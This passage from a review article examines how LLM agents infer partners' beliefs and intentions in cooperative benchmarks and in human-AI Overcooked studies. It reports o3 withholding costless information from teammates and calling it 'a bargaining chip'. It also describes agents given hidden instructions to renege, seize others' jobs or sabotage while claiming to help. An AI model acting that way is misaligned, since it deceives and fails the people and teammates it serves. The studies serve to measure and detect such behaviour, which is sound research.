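Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) wrote 198 multiple-choice questions for *LLM-Coordination*, three about each of 66 moments from four cooperative games. The environment question is about facts such as how many onions a pot still needs. The theory-of-mind question is about what the partner intends to do or needs to know. The joint-planning question is about the best next action, which an agent has to choose throughout a real game.

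Of the 66 moments, 25 come from Overcooked-AI and 28 from Hanabi, a card game in which players build five colored stacks in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. In one question, the game has just begun, so every stack needs a 1. Bob holds a white 1, a white 4 and three other cards, none of them a 1. A hint about his white cards would leave him to choose between two cards, while a hint about his 1s would identify only the white 1, which he can safely play.

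GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the environment questions correctly. It and GPT-4o also did well on the theory-of-mind questions, but other models did less well on them. No model reached 40% on joint planning, and some open models did worse than random guessing.

The two GPT-4 models seem to have had more trouble choosing an action than reading their partner, which fits the belief-action gap in the burrito kitchen. But the planning questions may just be harder, since a player in Hanabi can have 16 legal actions and only one counts as correct. A better check would be how often a model chose the wrong action when it got the other two questions right. Agashe and colleagues don't report this.

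Answering the theory-of-mind questions is also easier than working out what a real partner wants. The cooking example gives Bob's position, what he is holding and the state of the pots, but not his recent moves. The model has to work out what a sensible cook would do next, so the question can't test whether it would misread a cook with odd habits.

Agashe and colleagues also had four of the models play the games with copies of themselves. In Collab Capture, two agents corner a thief in a set of rooms, and in Collab Escape, they repair generators while avoiding a killer.

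| Model | Overcooked-AI, average of five layouts | Collab Capture, success | Collab Escape, success | Hanabi, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 183 | 100% | 83% | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 135 | 100% | 67% | 8.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 101 | 92% | 50% | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48 | 67% | 33% | 1.3 |

GPT-4-turbo beat the trained agents on three of the five cooking layouts, even though it failed most of the planning questions. The questions were chosen to cover awkward moments, and a second-best move usually still gets the soup made. In Hanabi, trained agents scored about 24 when playing with copies of themselves, far more than any language model.

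In Overcooked-AI, success correlated strongly with scores on the environment questions and less strongly with scores on the theory-of-mind questions. In Hanabi, it correlated strongly with both. But with four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The models also rank in nearly the same order in every game, so general ability could explain all of these correlations even if reasoning about the partner plays no special role.

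An ablation gives more direct evidence. Having GPT-4-turbo interpret its partner's last action before choosing its own raised its Hanabi score from 10.3 to 13.3 and its success rate in Collab Escape from 50% to 83%, probably from three wins out of six to five. Checking each chosen card for fatal mistakes added 6 points in Hanabi, twice as much as interpreting the partner's action. GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old, and newer models may need neither step.

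### Telling a lie from a mistake

In those games, the partner always wants the team to win, but in the household benchmark *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), one person may be trying to hinder another. In one example, Kevin asks Jessica where a magazine is, and she sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. She may have lied or made an honest mistake, but the question includes the premise that she knows what is in the cabinet, which makes a lie the best explanation.

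The benchmark has 225 simulated scenes and 900 questions, each with three possible answers. A video shows part of what happens, and text describes the rest, such as a conversation. The questions are about where a person thinks an object is ("belief"), whether someone is helping, hindering or acting independently ("social goal"), and what one person thinks the other wants ("belief about goal").

| | Belief | Social goal | Belief about goal | Average |
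|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 94% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 44% | 47% | 56% |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 94% | 37% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 40% | 44% | 51% |
| LIMP | 93% | 68% | 69% | 77% |

Random guessing would score 33%. On social goals, no system except LIMP scored above 46%, including several not shown in the table. Most models could work out what a person believed when told in the question that the person was helping, but had trouble when told that the person was hindering. They seem to have had difficulty reasoning from the assumption that someone was acting in bad faith.

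Errors in recognizing actions explain little of why the models misjudge goals. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct list of everyone's actions, its score rose only from 51% to 53%. Prompting the models to reason step by step didn't help either.

LIMP, the researchers' own method, uses GPT-4o for inverse planning. For each possible answer, GPT-4o writes down what the person would have to believe and want, then estimates how likely each of the person's actions and statements would be if that were true. If someone puts a potato in the fridge and then tells a housemate who wants one that it is there, the statement would be unlikely if the person were trying to hinder the housemate. LIMP multiplies the estimates and picks the answer that makes the whole scene most likely.

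Without the planning step, LIMP scored 55%. Adding the step raised the score by about 21 points with the same language model, which is good evidence that better inference can prevent at least some misreading. GPT-4o was apparently much better at judging what a liar would say than at spotting a lie directly.

The test is still very different from working with someone in a shared kitchen. The questions supply the facts a reader needs, so a high score wouldn't show that a model becomes suspicious without prompting. A survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), notes that the test covers only two people and three social goals, and calls for tests of models as active agents. The human scores come from 18 people who answered a sample of 90 questions. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores may not reflect how current models would perform.

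### Withholding help that costs nothing

An agent can also know exactly what its teammate wants and not provide it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed an experiment in which agents have almost nothing to infer. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece. An agent can send a copy of any piece it holds without losing it or paying anything, and it is instructed to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

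The best policy is simply to ask for what is missing, send what others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that followed this policy finished 204 tasks on average, which serves as the ceiling.

To find out why the agents fell short, the researchers had a program take over one side of the exchange at a time. A low score when the program makes all the requests suggests that the agents withhold or delay information, because they only have to answer. If the program instead answers every request truthfully, the agents only have to ask and submit, so a low score suggests incompetence.

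They also tried three remedies in the ordinary version. The first added the simple policy to the instructions. The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, compared with $10,000 for a finished task. The third hid other agents' revenues, public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling. The last three columns are calculated from the reported changes.

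| Model | Ordinary version | Requests automated | Replies automated | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
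| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 both did badly in the ordinary version, for opposite reasons. Flash answered requests well but was poor at asking and submitting, while o3 was poor at sharing information. It reached 95% when the program sent the information for it, but only 15% when its one job was to share.

The thoughts the agents wrote before acting support this reading of o3. Yadav and colleagues found that 39% of o3's thoughts explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. In one, o3 called some information "a great bargaining chip", although the task had no market and o3 could gain nothing by trading. Such text may be a rationalization of a choice rather than its cause, but here it matches o3's behavior.

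The evidence that o3-mini withheld pieces is weaker, since it answered 95% of the requests it received in the ordinary version. But its output fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling when the program sent the requests automatically. Those requests go to every holder of every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have handled the volume badly. The main text of the paper doesn't explain the drop. Counting the requests each agent received and answered in the automatic version would help to distinguish overload from unwillingness.

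The paper's explanation of which models each intervention helps only partly matches its results. According to the paper, spelling out the policy helps models that lack competence, while the bonus helps those that withhold. This fits o3, which nearly tripled its output with the bonus. But GPT-5-mini, which the automated tests classed as withholding, gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. Those instructions also tell agents to send what others ask for, so they address both problems. Hiding information had mixed effects and made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse.

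The title also slightly overstates the results, which show that a capable model can be unhelpful but not that more capable models tend to be. Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability and performance on this task was 0.16, and with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

o3 already had its teammates' requests in writing, so better goal inference would not solve its problem here. An agent making a request might infer which teammates were unlikely to reply and ask someone else, if anyone else had the information.

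### A bad cook in a team of four

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested what happens when a team trusts a member it shouldn't. Four agents running on GPT-5.4-mini make onion and tomato soup for 180 seconds in an expanded version of Overcooked-AI, with a shared chat. Two of them deliver ingredients, one slices them and loads the pots, and one cooks and serves. In some games, Player 2, who delivers tomatoes, has one of three sets of hidden instructions:

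- The Reneger agrees to do a job in chat and then does a different one.
- The Misallocator does its own job but also keeps taking over other cooks' jobs. If somebody objects, it claims to be helping.
- The Disruptor keeps its word and its role, but leaves food on inconvenient tables.

Each of them misbehaves in its own way in about 30% of the relevant steps, compared with 2–3% for an ordinary Player 2. The next table shows averages across three kitchens, with 30 games in each.

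| Player 2 | Soups served | Action step when the team first noticed a problem | Games with a corrective remark aimed at Player 2 | Games where such a remark also described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

The Disruptor did the most damage and was the slowest to be detected. The losses it caused were statistically significant in all three kitchens, while the Reneger's were significant in only one and the Misallocator's in none. The Disruptor was also the most harmful in repeat tests with Gemini 3 Flash, an open Qwen model and two other GPT-5.4 models.

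Teams could reach the high rates in the fourth column without recognizing bad faith. "Player 2, bring the tomato slice to the board now" counts as a corrective remark, but a cook might say this to a loyal teammate. A separate program prompts agents to speak when it detects a stalled pot or a repeated action, without telling them the cause. Heo and colleagues report these rates only for games with a bad member, so it isn't clear how often ordinary teams would make the same remarks to Player 2.

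Heo and colleagues don't report how often teams blamed the wrong cook, but they describe it happening. With the Misallocator, players at first spread blame around the team because Player 2 looked busy and useful. In a small pilot with five games per kitchen, the researchers also gave the Disruptor's instructions to other players. Teams took until step 118 or 138 to name a Disruptor who worked at the pots or the slicing board, compared with step 72 to 77 for one who delivered ingredients. The researchers think the team was blaming the delivery cooks in the meantime.

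Talking about the problem helped only when it led the others to reorganize, because Player 2 followed its hidden instructions regardless of what they said. With the Reneger, speakers took on a job themselves in 48% of corrective remarks, and output recovered after the team noticed the problem. With the Disruptor, agents repeated the same request without new information in 64 of 90 games, and output hardly recovered.

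Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when a single message both names the cook and describes the problem. Games with such a message did go better, averaging 6.4 soups with the Reneger, compared with about 4.8 (calculated from the published figures) in games where the team only addressed Player 2. But the messages may not have caused the difference, because a team that is keeping track of its kitchen will probably both write better messages and cook better. Rewriting the agents' messages to add or remove the description would test this.

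### The price of suspicion

The researchers then told the other three agents that, whenever progress fell short, they should name the responsible player, state the problem and give an instruction. In teams with an ordinary Player 2, this cut output from 8.0 soups to 5.0. The agents treated normal delays as somebody's fault, and each accusation interrupted both the speaker and the accused cook.

The reported benefit is much less certain. The paper reports an increase from 2.7 to 4.8 soups for teams with a Disruptor, but its other results, shown in the table above, put the average for those teams at 4.7 under the original prompt. If 4.7 is right, the stronger prompt barely helped them. Either set of figures still shows harm to ordinary teams, since their average in the table is 7.4.

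An agent could be suspicious more selectively by counting how often a teammate misplaces food. Suppose one teammate in 100 is a Disruptor, and a Disruptor misplaces food 30% of the time and an ordinary cook 2% of the time. Each misplaced item multiplies the odds that the teammate is a Disruptor by 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, and each well-placed item multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.71. If the teammate misplaces one item out of three, the probability that they are a Disruptor is only 7%, so the agent should keep cooking. If they misplace three out of ten, it is 76%. An ordinary cook would misplace three items in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten.

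This is ordinary inverse planning with a Disruptor added to the list of possibilities. Like CLIPS, the agent can't infer anything that isn't on its list. Heo and colleagues also suggest watching the movement of ingredients and the rate of output, but they didn't test an agent that does so. Such an agent wouldn't need to decide whether Player 2 was malicious or clumsy, because it should fetch the tomatoes itself either way.

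## What changes when the partner is a person?

Most simulated kitchens pause while the language model selects an action, but a human partner keeps cooking. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) puts the pace of Overcooked at about three actions a second. When GPT-3.5 chose every skill in that study, it took an average of 4.2 seconds to choose one after a command. A person can make about 12 moves in that time, so a teammate who was on the way to get a dish may already be serving the soup.

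Models that reason at length are slower still. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 language models in a burger kitchen that runs at four time steps a second. The reasoning model o3-mini took 5.1 seconds, or about 20 time steps, to choose a skill. Running the kitchen alone, it finished with a negative score because missed orders lose points. GPT-4o scored highest of the 28, with 46 points, but a fixed-rule program with no language model scored 65.

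Co-π-tree avoids this delay because GPT-4o writes its rules before the game. Another solution is to run a slow model and a fast one side by side.

### A slow model for meaning and a fast one for cooking

The Hierarchical Language Agent, which Liu and colleagues built in 2023, has three layers. GPT-3.5 interprets the person's commands, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chooses skills, and a script turns each skill into moves. If the person asks for three chopped tomatoes and later says "one more", GPT-3.5 uses the earlier command to interpret the request and sends the smaller model an instruction to chop one more tomato.

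The smaller model follows the person's instruction literally until GPT-3.5 returns this interpretation, and the agent then switches to the inferred meaning. GPT-3.5 also sends the person messages and keeps checking whether the command has been completed. An agent without that check kept making a soup that the person had requested once, long after the order was gone.

To choose a skill, the program combines the small model's preference with a hand-written value for how much each skill helps the team score:

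score of a skill = log(model's probability) + α × value

The weight α is small until the agent has carried out the person's command, so that the request matters most, and larger afterwards. The agent infers intentions only from what the person says, and it cooks if the person is silent.

Liu and colleagues tested the agent on 30 commands, ten each of three kinds. Some gave an exact number, some only hinted at what the person wanted ("Alice Soup is about to timeout!"), and some referred back to an earlier command. The agent tried each command five times and passed if it succeeded within 60 seconds at least three times. The table shows how many commands of each kind it passed.

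| Version | Exact number | Hint | Refers back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| No intention reasoning | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Intention, chat and progress check in one prompt | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Large model only | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Small model only | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Without the intention step, the agent completed only four fewer commands out of 30, and another set of commands could easily give a different gap. The step also affected speed. The published average times count each failure as 60 seconds. When failures are excluded, the full agent took about 14 seconds on commands that referred back to an earlier one, while the version without intention reasoning took about 28. Both versions took about 13 seconds on the other two kinds of command. The inference therefore saved time on the commands with the least clear wording. However, asking GPT-3.5 to infer the intention, chat and check progress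 all in one prompt worked worse than skipping the inference.

### Sixty volunteers

Liu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, 15 for each of four kitchens. The volunteers practiced with three of the agents, played one scored game with each, and ranked them. The table gives the volunteers' average scores and the agents' response times, which the researchers measured separately. A soup is worth 15 to 20 points.

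| Agent | Time to choose a skill | Time per move | Ring | Bottleneck | Partition | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 4.16 s | 0.61 s | 81 | 102 | 33 | 61 |
| Small model only | 2.30 s | 0.28 s | 93 | 104 | 58 | 71 |
| Full agent | 1.07 s | 0.08 s | 114 | 130 | 100 | 117 |

Averaged over the kitchens, people scored 42% more with the full agent than with the small model alone, and 67% more than with the large model alone. Scores varied a lot between games, but the full agent's lead in each kitchen is larger than chance would usually produce with 15 people. The paper's claim that the full agent responds an order of magnitude faster than its best competitor is too strong, since its response time of 0.08 seconds is only 3.5 times as fast as the competitor's 0.28.

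Volunteers' preferences matched the scores. In the overall rankings, the full agent led each rival by more than 30 percentage points, measured as the share of volunteers who preferred it minus the share who preferred the rival. After the scored games, its lead over the large model alone reached 50 points, meaning about three in four volunteers preferred it if there were no ties.

This is good evidence that people need a fast partner, but we can learn little from it about the value of inferring their intentions. The large model could interpret commands and still came last, because its answers arrived too late. The small model alone lacked the intention step, but it also lacked the chat and the progress check. No volunteer played with the version that lacked only the intention step.

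### Inferring what a silent person knows, prefers and intends

Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DPMT*, adapted this design for a partner who gives no commands. In their agent, GPT-4o studies the person's recent actions while a small Llama model chooses skills. The name stands for "dual process multi-scale theory of mind", after the psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. GPT-4o describes the person at three scales, using each answer to help with the next:

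- Domain knowledge is what the person knows about the ingredients, orders and tools, such as whether they understand the steps of a recipe.
- Cognitive style is how they like to work. They might complete whole orders alone or share out the jobs, and they might keep to one strategy or switch at random.
- Domain intention covers both their next move and their current skill, such as chopping a tomato.

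These descriptions go out of date at very different rates. A person who likes preparing ingredients will probably still be doing so when GPT-4o replies, but at three actions a second, a prediction of their next move is useful for only a third of a second. Li and colleagues don't report how quickly GPT-4o answered. Their ablation removed the next move and the current skill together, so it can't show whether predicting the next move helped.

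A human controlled the other cook in both of the study's experiments. In the first, the human followed a fixed strategy, so the results are closer to those from a scripted partner. Each agent played five games in each kitchen. In the second, 30 participants played in their own way with all four agents and rated them on a five-point scale. The table gives the scores from the first experiment, then the ratings from the second.

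| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPMT | 121 / 4.1 | 101 / 4.0 | 104 / 4.0 |
| DPMT with Qwen-72B in place of GPT-4o | 100 / 3.5 | 95 / 3.7 | 105 / 3.9 |
| DPMT without any inference about the person | 44 / 2.2 | 23 / 2.2 | 9 / 2.0 |
| Hierarchical Language Agent, no commands | 99 / 3.1 | 60 / 2.8 | 87 / 3.2 |

Removing all three scales lowered DPMT's score by between 77 and 95 points. This drop must reflect more than the loss of its knowledge of the partner, because the Hierarchical Language Agent also makes no inferences about a silent person and still scored between 60 and 99. The stripped-down DPMT blocked routes, repeated tasks and let soups burn, so its small model may have depended on GPT-4o's text for general direction. In the Hierarchical Language Agent, the hand-written values guide the small model.

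DPMT's lead over the Hierarchical Language Agent is a fairer measure of what the inference added. It was 22 points in Ring, 41 in Bottleneck and 17 in Quick, or about one to three soups. With five games each, only the lead in Bottleneck is clearly too large to be luck. Some of DPMT's advantage may also come from a better language model, since the original Hierarchical Language Agent used GPT-3.5. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen-72B, DPMT's lead in Ring fell to one point.

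They also removed the scales one at a time in the first experiment and plotted the results without giving the numbers. Every removal lowered the average score in every kitchen. Removing the intention scale lowered it a lot in Quick, and removing the style scale lowered it noticeably in Bottleneck, where the cooks share a narrow passage. These results come from the fixed-strategy games, and someone who never changes strategy is the easiest kind of person to classify. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the 30 participants, so the effect of removing each scale with ordinary players is unknown.

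The 30 participants' scores, also plotted without numbers, put the agents in much the same order. So did their ratings, but each rating averages answers about how well the agent cooked, how smoothly the pair worked together and how well the agent understood its partner. People may have rated an agent highly because it made more soup. Studies of trained agents have handled this better. Biswas and colleagues asked their 25 participants separately whether the agent was proactive and whether it adapted to them, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* asked 73 people whether each agent adapted, got in their way or frustrated them.

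### Feeling understood

A person also forms beliefs about the agent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied teams in which the person and the agent each form beliefs about the other, using data from 68 participants and an agent built on GPT-4o mini. They switched the agent's theory-of-mind module on or off and varied who could send messages: both players, only the agent, only the person, or neither.

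With a scripted teammate, the module raised the average score from 115.5 to 136, a gain worth about one burger. With people, it made no statistically significant difference to the score. But people said they understood the agent better when the module was on, and felt that the agent understood them better too.

The scores may differ because people, unlike the script, can make up for the agent's mistakes. People also vary more than a script, so the experiment may have missed a modest benefit. Either way, feeling understood was not a reliable sign that the team was performing better.

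Most participants thought messages added to their burden, and teams scored lower when both players could send them. A message such as "I will make the next BeefBurger" saves the person from guessing, but reading it distracts them from beef that may be about to burn. Volunteers liked talking with the Hierarchical Language Agent, but in that game they could speak aloud or pause to type. The burden probably depends a lot on whether the game keeps running while people communicate.

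### When people prefer the partner that scores less

The same research group later built DPT-Agent, described in a 2025 paper. A program with fixed rules keeps the agent cooking, so it never has to wait for the language model to reply. Meanwhile, the model reads the history of the game and writes up to 100 words about the person's habits. If the person likes preparing ingredients, for instance, the agent might concentrate on serving. The model also writes guidelines based on past mistakes, then turns its notes into conditional orders, such as cooking more beef when fewer than three pieces are on the way.

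Zhang and colleagues tested DPT-Agent with 71 university students and kept the data from 68, of whom 36 played in one kitchen and 32 in another. Each student played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. ReAct and Reflexion used the same fixed-rule program as DPT-Agent. After the games, the students ranked the agents by how well they cooperated and by preference, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last.

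| Agent | Kitchen 1: score | Kitchen 1: cooperation / preference | Kitchen 2: score | Kitchen 2: cooperation / preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT-Agent | 112 ± 5 | 107 / 101 | 161 ± 8 | 83 / 89 |
| DPT-Agent without theory of mind | 103 ± 7 | 86 / 91 | 152 ± 8 | 94 / 95 |
| Reflexion | 98 ± 7 | 79 / 80 | 120 ± 11 | 78 / 73 |
| ReAct | 99 ± 10 | 88 / 88 | 115 ± 9 | 65 / 63 |

In the second kitchen, the version without theory of mind scored lower than the full agent, but the students ranked it higher on both cooperation and preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people like a partner who does more of the work, since that version carried out 62% of the key steps and the full agent 59%. This is possible, but the differences in work and rankings are both within the margin of error. If all 32 students had ranked the agents at random, two given agents would end up at least 11 points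 apart about three times in ten. The full agent's 21-point lead for cooperation in the first kitchen is stronger evidence, though still short of the usual 5% significance threshold.

The paper describes the score gain from the theory-of-mind module as significant, but the published error bars don't support this. The gain was 8 points in one kitchen and 9 in the other, about half a burger's worth of points, and both gains were smaller than their standard errors. Comparing each student's scores with and without the module might give a more precise answer. Without such a comparison, a study would need roughly 320 to 440 people per kitchen to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

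A small benefit is still plausible. The 20 volunteers who played with Co-π-tree also scored highest when it used its predictions about them. With scripted partners, DPT-Agent averaged 47 points across 17 language models with the module and 44 without it, and the module helped 10 of them. Longer games would make such differences easier to detect. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which introduced the trained agent TALENTS, used four-minute games with people, in part to reduce randomness and give the agents time to adapt.

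The human study also did not pair people with the fixed-rule program alone. In the earlier test with no partner, that program scored 65, while DPT-Agent with GPT-4o-mini and no theory of mind scored 21. People might therefore have done just as well with a partner that had no language model.
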